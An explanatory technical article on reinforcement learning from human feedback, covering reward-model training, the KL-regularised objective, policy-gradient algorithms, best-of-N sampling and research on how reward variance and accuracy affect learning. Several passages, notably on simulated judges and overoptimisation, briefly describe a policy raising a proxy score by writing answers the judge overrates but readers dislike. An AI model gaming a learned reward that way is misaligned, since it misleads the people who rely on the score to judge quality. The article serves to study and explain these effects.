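# Policy optimisation from learned reward models: how reward quality limits learning and what forgetting costs when fine-tuning continues

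## How a learned reward trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further after it has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single score. The language model is then trained to write answers that score highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, tone or the faithfulness of a summary. The score only estimates what people want, so training can raise it without improving the answers. Training can also damage abilities the model already had.

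Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as an objective mismatch, because a model that captures the statistics of text does not necessarily serve its user's goals. Training directly on the user's goal would remove the mismatch, but for many goals, such as a funny reply, no one can state the target. Developers can instead train the model to imitate examples of good answers, or they can infer the objective behind people's judgements and optimise that. They usually do both, starting with imitation.

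The method began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed non-experts pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. They fitted a reward model to these choices while training the agent to maximise the reward it predicted. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only been trained to imitate examples. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries,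 and controlling for length lowered the preference by about five percentage points.

### From examples to a score

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a purely pretrained model asked for the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned one answers "Paris". The fine-tuned model is the starting point for reinforcement learning, where it is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. Developers keep a frozen copy, the reference policy π_ref, to measure how far the policy drifts from it.

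Next, the policy, often along with other sources, produces several answers to the same prompt, and a person compares two of them and marks the better one. Christiano's team chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains. Comparisons are still noisy. Stiennon and colleagues, who released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, trained their labellers closely, but the labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

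The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x,y). To connect these numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like Elo ratings in chess. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

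Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over the dataset,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient update raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

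Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries. The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap between two scores is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random. A more serious weakness is that the loss constrains scores only on the kinds of answers in the dataset. For other answers the network extrapolates, and Chaudhari and colleagues count the resulting wrong scores among the main limitations of the method. It is therefore useful to distinguish the proxy reward, the score that training maximises, from the true reward, the quality people want.

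### The objective and its ideal solution

The last stage trains the policy against the reward model. In the notation of Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, the quantity to maximise, averaged over the training prompts, is

E[r(x,y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the policy itself samples the answers y. The KL divergence is the average, over those answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), in units called nats. It is zero when the two distributions coincide. At 2 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about seven times (e²) as likely under the policy as under the reference. The coefficient λ, which many authors write as β, sets the price of drifting.

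Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single style of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those used to train the reward model, for which its scores are somewhat reliable. Razin and colleagues add that the penalty helps the policy retain what it learned earlier.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few steps. Dividing by −λ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

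log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ)) ].

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all answers. Let Z(x) be its sum, and divide by it. The expression then becomes the KL divergence between π and the rescaled denominator, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot influence. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

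π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over λ.

A reward gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and 148 at λ = 0.2. Errors in the reward model are amplified in the same way, so at λ = 0.2 an answer that it overrates by one point ends up with odds 148 times too high. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text, so training instead moves towards the solution in small steps and may stop far short of it.

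### How policy gradients take those steps

Policy-gradient methods sample answers from the current policy, score them, and change the parameters in proportion to

A(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

The gradient term is the direction that makes answer y more likely. The advantage A is the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt, so the update raises the probability of answers that score above the average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Subtracting the average leaves the expected update unchanged but makes it much less noisy. The true average is unknown, and the three common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it.

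Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The advantage at each token is the return that followed minus this prediction. Different parts of an answer can therefore receive different credit, but this requires keeping another large model in memory. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio in the desired direction, its gradient becomes zero until the next batch.

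REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does not use the extra network. It samples K answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other K − 1. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, also samples a group of answers, but it subtracts the whole group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on updates. In their usual form, both algorithms give every token in an answer the same advantage.

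Suppose four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0. RLOO gives them advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33, while GRPO gives 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the scores shrink to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, RLOO's advantages shrink tenfold but GRPO's stay the same. GRPO's division by the standard deviation thus amplifies small differences in score, whether they reflect quality or noise in the reward model. Lambert notes a related bias with right-or-wrong rewards, where GRPO gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

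A stripped-down case shows where the probability goes. Take a single prompt and a finite list of answers, and give each answer y its own adjustable number, or logit, θ(y), so that π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(z)). The average reward is V = Σ π(z) r(z). Raising θ(y) by a small amount raises π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers every other π(z) at the rate π(y)π(z). Adding up the effects on V gives

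dV/dθ(y) = π(y)r(y) − π(y) Σ π(z)r(z) = π(y) · (r(y) − V) = π(y) · A(y).

Gradient ascent therefore makes each logit grow in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage.

For example, suppose the policy gives a mediocre answer with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.55, so the advantages are −0.05 and 0.45. Multiplying by the probabilities gives logit changes of −0.045 and +0.045 for a step of size 1, which raises the good answer's probability from 10% to 10.8%. If both answers had started at 50%, a step of size 1 would have raised the good answer's probability to 56%. Repeated steps eventually make the better answer dominant in both cases, but the probability of a good answer rises slowly if the answer is rare or its reward is barely higher than the others.

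To include the KL penalty, the same rule uses r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of r(y). The updates stop when this quantity is equal for all answers, which happens exactly at the reweighted policy above.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of the rule in which answers share features. An update to one answer's logit then also moves the logits of similar answers in the same direction. Their analysis still assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network. The rule is best read as a guide to the direction and relative speed of learning, not as a forecast for a particular run.

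### Best-of-N sampling

There is a way to use a reward model without training the policy at all. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Larger N means stronger selection and more drift from the reference policy, and researchers usually calculate that drift as

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Each answer has a percentile u in the reference policy's ranking by score. A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of N answers falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the density of its percentile is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log N + (N − 1) · E[log u]. For the best of N, the average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

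The formula gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. This value grows with the logarithm of N, so each further nat soon requires almost three times as many samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula for the KL divergence, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, drawing more samples can at most make the good one certain. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The derivation assumes in effect that the N samples are all different. This is nearly true when the probability of every answer is far below 1/N², as it tends to be for long free-form text. The formula can greatly overstate the KL divergence for yes-or-no questions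 or for a policy that keeps repeating itself.

### Simulated judges

To tell whether a rising proxy reward still means better answers, researchers need the true reward at many points during training, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a strong reward model in place of people. This judge, a six-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against a smaller model and scored the results with the judge. The judge's score served as the "true" reward, which they could measure at any point with little computation.

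Researchers have used simulated preferences since the method was introduced. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their experiments with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also used simulated preferences for the same reasons, speed and objective measurement.

A simulated judge leaves out much of what makes people difficult to learn from. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher judge score as better, so their labels contained none of the disagreement that Stiennon's team measured among careful humans. The judge also shared an architecture with the reward models trained on its labels, which probably makes it easier to imitate than a person. Most importantly, the judge is itself a learned model with flaws. If the policy learns to write something that the judge scores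 highly but a reader would dislike, the experiment records an improvement. Although people can be harder to learn from, human feedback led to better play than the game's own reward in some of Christiano's tasks, perhaps because people gave credit for progress that the game did not reward. Results with simulated judges are good evidence about how a proxy and its target diverge, but weaker evidence about how much training it takes for this to happen with human labels.

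### Learned rewards in current pipelines

Training now uses verifiable rewards alongside reward models. A rule or test computes a verifiable reward, for instance by checking the final answer to a maths problem or running a program's unit tests. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that Lambert helped to develop, was trained with supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. By Lambert's account, DeepSeek's R1 was instead trained at large scale on verifiable reasoning problems early on, and reward models for general preferences were added in a last stage, along with more verifiable problems.

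The 2026 recipes for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 split the work further. Each trains about ten specialist models and then distils them into one student. Companies with leading closed models do not publish full recipes, so how much of their training relies on learned rewards is unknown. The open recipes suggest that developers still use reward models where no rule can check the answer.

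Learned and verifiable rewards are not sharply distinct. Shang and colleagues point out that verifiable rewards are often imperfect proxies too, since a maths checker usually ignores the intermediate steps and unit tests never cover every case. Training on checkable problems can also improve answers to open-ended ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, improved from 26.5 to 64.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, after reinforcement learning on maths problems with a verifier and no reward model. The model had no previous chat training, so part of this gain may just reflect learning to answer in the expected form.

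### Catastrophic forgetting

Each additional stage of training can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities or preferences learned earlier. This happens because all of a model's abilities share one set of parameters, while the training objective covers only the current prompts. Training therefore favours changes that raise the reward on those prompts, even if they worsen answers to others. The KL penalty offers only indirect protection, since it too measures drift only on the training prompts. In the same experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base, supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 chat examples cut the score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 71.6 to 46.2. When the new training aims at human preferences, researchers call the drop in other abilities an alignment tax. Forgetting is not inevitable, however. Tülu 3's final stage used only a narrow set of checkable prompts, and Lambert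 reports that the model kept its abilities across a broad range of other tasks.

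## Choosing a reward model that suits the model being trained

Developers often pick a reward model from a public leaderboard that ranks models by how often they identify the best of several answers. Policy-gradient training also needs the scores to differ enough across the answers the policy is likely to write, because each update is proportional to those differences. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still lead to arbitrarily slow learning if its scores on likely answers are nearly equal.

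### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

For a prompt x and pairs of answers from some source, ranking accuracy is the probability that the reward model r and the true reward r* put a pair in the same order:

accuracy = P[ sign(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) = sign(r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′)) ].

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on where the answer pairs come from. Off-policy accuracy uses answers from other sources, usually a fixed benchmark or dataset. On-policy accuracy uses answers sampled from the policy, which are the only answers the reward model scores during training. The two can differ widely, and one reward model in the experiments below ordered 76% of dataset pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs sampled from the policy.

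Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the policy's answers to one prompt:

variance = E[(r(x,y) − average reward)²] = ½ · E[(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))²],

where y and y′ are independent samples from the policy. The second form has a direct link to training. When RLOO samples two answers per prompt, their advantages are the gap between the two scores and its negative, so reward variance is half the average squared advantage. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Shrinking every score to a thousandth of its size leaves accuracy unchanged and cuts the variance by a factor of a million.

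Variance depends on the units of the score, so comparing reward models requires a common scale. Razin's team sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts, subtracted the mean of all 5,000 scores and divided by their standard deviation. The total variance is then 1, and it is the sum of the reward variance, which is the variance among answers to the same prompt averaged over prompts, and the variance between prompts. A reward variance of 0.63 means that 63% of the total comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The other 37% comes from some prompts getting higher scores on average than others, a difference that is subtracted out when the advantage is computed.

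*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a similar split in language models used as judges. Their scores can look good in aggregate, mostly because they track differences between prompts, but they only weakly indicate which answer to a given prompt is better. The study covered selection among fixed candidates and included no RLHF training.

### Why close scores give a small gradient

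In the simplified policy with one logit per answer, each logit grows at the rate π(y)·A(y), the answer's probability times its advantage. The squared length of the gradient is therefore

Σ π(y)² A(y)² ≤ Σ π(y) A(y)² = reward variance,

since no probability exceeds 1. The gradient can never be longer than the standard deviation of the reward.

Suppose the policy writes a mediocre answer 60% of the time and a good one 40% of the time. If the reward model scores them 0 and 1, a gradient step of size 1 moves their logits by −0.24 and +0.24. If it scores them 0 and 0.01, the ranking is the same, but each logit moves by only 0.0024. A large gap in scores barely helps if the policy almost never writes one of the answers. If both common answers score 0 and a one-in-a-million answer scores 1, that answer's logit rises by about a millionth.

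The bound is harder to prove for a real language model, which shares its parameters across all tokens and answers. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3, or the variance to the power 1/3. The constant is larger when answers are longer or the parameters affect the logits more strongly. The same bound applies to PPO at the start of each iteration, before the policy has moved away from the one that produced the samples.

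The bound holds whatever the average reward is. If all of a policy's likely answers are equally poor, the gradient is as small as if they were all excellent. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because its gradient usually stays large while the target answers are improbable. The 2023 experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, two small, older models, on seven text-generation tasks with rewards such as automatic text metrics. Three of the tasks had many prompts with poor average reward and almost no reward variance, and reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to those prompts.

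A small gradient at the start does not by itself prove that learning will be slow, since the gradient could grow quickly once the policy begins to move. The 2025 paper closes this gap by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is then at least

C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

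where the average runs over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. A thousandfold cut in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The result applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and to any other reward function, because a policy whose parameters hardly move cannot improve by any measure. For the simplified policy, the paper's bound grows with the variance to the power −1/2, and a thousandfold cut raises it about 32 times.

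The theorem predicts the length of a run poorly. The factor C shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length and is tiny for answers of several hundred tokens. The bound also changes slowly with variance. In the main experiment below, the highest variance is 5.7 times the lowest, but this changes the bound by a factor of only 1.8.

### Why no single reward model is best

Razin and colleagues draw two conclusions from the bound. The first is that accuracy alone does not make a reward model effective, which they show by constructing two extreme cases. One reward model ranks all answers correctly, but its scores lie within an interval of width 1/T. The time the policy needs to learn grows at least in proportion to T, which can be arbitrarily large. The other reward model gives a score of 1 to a single very good answer and scores close to 0 to all the rest, in the wrong order. If there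 are |Y| possible answers, it orders at most a fraction 2/|Y| of the pairs correctly, which is 0.2% for 1,000 answers. The policy nevertheless learns quickly, in a time inversely proportional to the starting probability of the good answer, provided the KL penalty is small enough.

Nobody would train such a reward model, and the construction does not imply that accuracy is harmful. The full theorem covers almost every combination of accuracies, so at nearly any accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning.

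The second example shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. In it, a and b are both good answers. One reward model gives 1 to a and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for b. A policy that already produces a fairly often but almost never produces b learns quickly from the first. The second gives nearly all of this policy's samples −1, so the reward variance is close to zero and learning stalls. The result is reversed for a policy that produces b fairly often but almost never a. The proof gives both policies the same average true reward at the start, so the difference in learning isn't due to one starting out better. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy cannot reflect this dependence.

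### The main experiment

The 2025 paper tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, served as the simulated judge, so "true reward" here means ArmoRM's score.

The team trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts, with all answer pairs labelled by the judge. The models differed in the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy instead of from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model used the judge's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which kept its accuracy perfect. The team then trained the policy with RLOO on about 8,300 other prompts, with two answers per prompt and three runs for each reward model. For comparison, they also trained the policy on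 the judge's unaltered scores.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained on 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Trained on 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained on 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Trained on 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
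| Judge with compressed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Judge, unaltered | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the compressed judge raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models even raised the judge's score faster than training on that score directly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The best predictor, at 0.940, was the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of pairs. An epoch in this software covers only half the prompts, so these correlations come from early in training.

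The negative correlation with accuracy is partly an effect of the design. Variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation above 0.99 among the five trained reward models in the table, so those five can't be used to determine which property speeds up learning. The compressed judge has perfect accuracy but low variance, and the slow learning it produces pulls the correlation with accuracy below zero. Razin's team acknowledge that the sign depends on which reward models the comparison includes. The compression is also artificial, because it removes nearly all the signal from half the prompts and leaves the other half intact. The team report similar trends with other percentages of prompts and other compression factors.

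Four repeats with Pythia-1B, a smaller model, give a more cautious picture. The table shows Pearson correlations after one epoch.

| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and true gain | On-policy accuracy and true gain | Variance plus accuracy and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, main experiment | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
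| Pythia-1B, different score normalisation | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, different judge | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward model's data | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

Variance predicts the rise in the proxy reward well in most settings, as the theory predicts. Its correlation with the true reward is much weaker in every setting except the main experiment. The combined measure works well in four of the five settings but not in the last, where all five trained reward models had similar variances (0.685 to 0.755). With so few reward models in each setting, a single unusual one can change these correlations considerably. They support choosing a reward model by variance and accuracy together, but not by variance alone.

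### Public reward models

A second set of runs used four public reward models and several starting policies, with ArmoRM again as the judge. The cells show the gain in true reward, with reward variance in brackets.

| Starting policy | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.108 (0.549) | 0.173 (0.544) | 0.148 (0.528) | 0.176 (0.405) |
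| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.274 (0.644) | 0.320 (0.600) | 0.278 (0.562) | 0.280 (0.500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 (0.336) | 0.097 (0.299) | 0.124 (0.323) | 0.105 (0.261) |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. It never produced the largest true gain, because its on-policy accuracy was only 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.70 to 0.76 for the others. When a reward model has high variance and low accuracy, the policy moves quickly in a direction that is only partly right.

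A different reward model produced the largest gain for each policy, as the theory allows, though some of the differences are small. For Pythia-1B, the two largest gains differ by no more than the variation between runs, and the reward model with the largest gain had the lowest reward variance of the four. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a larger policy outside the table, all four gains lay between 0.091 and 0.099. A reward model's variance also depends heavily on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B's was 0.644 for the fine-tuned Llama model and 0.336 for the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

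### How far the theory carries over

The bound on learning time applies to any language model that uses a softmax to turn logits into probabilities. The two constructed examples need the tabular policy, with one logit per answer, because proving that a real network learns quickly is much harder. All the results assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a few samples. This probably makes low variance more harmful in practice, since the noise can be larger than a small gradient. A network's sensitivity to its parameters can also change during training and could make up for low variance, but the strong link between variance and proxy gain suggests that this does not happen in ordinary runs.

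Rescaling the scores, for example by multiplying them all by 100, did not change the trends in preliminary experiments by Razin's team. They attribute this to rescaling amplifying the noise too. Another reason is that Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, adjusts its steps to the overall size of the gradient, so a constant factor on every score changes little except that it weakens the KL penalty. Adam cannot correct differences between prompts, however, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, in which prompts with low variance still contribute almost nothing (Razin et al., 2023).

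GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales each prompt's scores separately, but it also amplifies noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as the answer's true quality plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.01. On a prompt where true quality has a variance of 0.09, 90% of the variance in scores comes from real differences in quality. On a prompt where true quality has a variance of 0.0001, only about 1% does, yet GRPO gives both prompts equal weight. Without the division, the second prompt's advantages would be about a third the size of the first's.

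*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, derives a minimum for the error in a prompt's estimated gradient when GRPO's division is used. If all else is equal, this minimum is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance and to the number of sampled answers. A prompt with a tenth of the variance therefore needs ten times as many answers for the same minimum error.

The same experiments on diversity and quality tested the division on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with GRPO against a learned reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The win rate on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, also judged by GPT-4o, rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards on maths problems. *Part I* (2025),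 a study of training techniques for reasoning models, found that removing the division helped when rewards were tightly concentrated, for example on easy training sets, and mattered little when they varied more.

With verifiable rewards, GRPO gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems because it changes what training maximises. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, plain policy gradient raises the average of p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO instead raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), which gives a small improvement in p a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)). This weight is 2 for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 7 for one it solves 2% or 98% of the time. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves everything, but they weight problems differently during training. When all the sampled answers to a problem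 get the same score, every advantage is zero, and rescaling cannot create a signal.

With GRPO, learning on low-variance prompts is therefore noisy rather than slow. In the 2025 paper's GRPO runs, the choice of reward model still mattered for Pythia-1B, where the true gain ranged from 0.067 to 0.131. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the four reward models gave results too close to tell apart.

Reshaping the scores before GRPO uses them may work better. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores in each group to maximise their variance while keeping their range, average and order. The adjusted scores take at most three distinct values: the maximum, the minimum and one in between. In runs with a Pythia model, true reward, as judged by ArmoRM, rose faster than with ordinary GRPO for both reward models tested. GRPO's normalisation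 removes the added spread, so the benefit presumably comes from the new spacing of the scores rather than their larger variance. A drawback is that answers with different scores can end up tied.

### When accuracy matters more

High-variance reward models speed up learning, but this advantage shrinks as training goes on. In the main experiment, true reward levelled off earlier under the trained reward models than it did under the judge, and under the trained models it could eventually fall. At the same true reward, the policy trained on the compressed judge was also much closer to the starting policy, in KL divergence, than those trained on less accurate reward models. The best choice of reward model may therefore depend on whether a developer has a fixed number of training steps or a fixed KL budget.

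In best-of-N sampling, variance does not matter, because a reward model with perfect ranking always picks the best of the N answers, however close the scores are. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides evidence on both uses. It is an accuracy benchmark in which the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four on most prompts. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions.

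The benchmark was much less informative about PPO. Its developers ran PPO on the supervised fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B with 17 different reward models. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. It reached roughly 60 with every decent reward model that was built on the same model family as the policy and trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO, even though these reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement. The developers advise applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

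Other comparisons also found that general accuracy benchmarks predict training results poorly. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models each. Even when ranking accuracy was measured on the training prompts, its rank correlation with the gain in a simulated judge's score was below 0.4. Variants of this measure that ignore mistakes unlikely to harm training usually had somewhat higher correlations, but these were also below 0.4.

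Reward model benchmarks can predict training results better when they more closely match the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train the same policy separately with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the differences in the results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark.

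A reward model's size may affect training in ways that accuracy scores do not show. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best Arena-Hard results after a correction for style, while the smallest mainly pushed the policy towards longer answers. Scores on the original RewardBench did not always predict which reward model would work best.

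### What to measure before a run

Both properties can be checked before training starts. In Razin's procedure, which is a reasonable default for measuring variance, the starting policy generates ten answers to each of 500 training prompts, using the sampling settings planned for training, and every candidate reward model scores all 5,000 answers. Each candidate's scores are then put on a common scale as described above, and their variance is computed within each prompt and averaged over prompts. The share of prompts with almost no variance is worth checking separately, because an average of 0.111 could mean that every prompt has a weak signal or, as with the compressed judge, that half of them have practically none. With ten answers, the variance estimate for a single prompt is typically off by about half the true value, so decisions to drop individual prompts need more samples.

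Measuring on-policy accuracy requires labels for pairs of the policy's own answers, from people or from a judge that is not among the candidates. The standard error is about two percentage points with 500 labelled pairs, which is too large to reliably distinguish a reward model at 66% from one at 62%, and about one point with 2,000. Using the same pairs for every candidate makes the comparison more precise. Noisy labels shrink the measured difference between reward models. If each label matches the true preference 80% of the time and the errors are independent of the reward model's, true accuracies of 66% and 59% will measure as roughly 60% and 55%.

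If both numbers are low, the main experiment's results favour training the reward model on pairs from the current policy. A mixture may be safer than these pairs alone. With 75% on-policy pairs, variance and on-policy accuracy were almost as high as with 100%, and accuracy on the dataset's answers was ten points higher. That accuracy may matter later, when the policy starts writing answers unlike its first ones.

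If the reward model is accurate enough but its rewards have almost no variance on many prompts, some supervised fine-tuning on those tasks may help by making better answers likely enough to be sampled. On some tasks in the 2023 experiments, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them.

Neither measurement reliably predicts the true gain, so they are best used to discard poor candidates. A more direct test is to do short trial runs with the remaining two or three reward models and have people or a separate judge score the results. But short runs favour reward models that raise quality quickly over those that remain reliable for longer, so a developer planning a long run should give more weight to accuracy.

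## Telling harmful reward errors from harmless ones

Ranking accuracy counts every misordered pair of answers equally. In policy-gradient training, however, a wrong score matters only if it changes which answers become more likely. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors on this basis and find that some do no harm and a few speed up learning. Their classification leads to a better measure of accuracy, but that measure still predicts training results poorly.

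### Errors that do no harm

Under the update rule, an answer's logit grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Either factor can make an error harmless.

If an answer scores below the policy's average, its advantage is negative and training makes it less likely. With exact gradients and small steps, the average score never falls, so an answer that starts below the average stays below it. If both scores are below the average, rating a poor answer −0.7 instead of −0.9 therefore changes only how fast it disappears. There are two exceptions. If the error puts the best available answer below the average, training suppresses that answer. And if a bad answer shares many features with a high-scoring one, updates to the high-scoring answer can make both more likely.

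An error in an answer's reward also has little effect if the policy almost never gives that answer. One reason is that an answer missing from a sampled batch cannot affect that batch's update. But Shang's team prove that the effect is also small with exact gradients, which include every possible answer.

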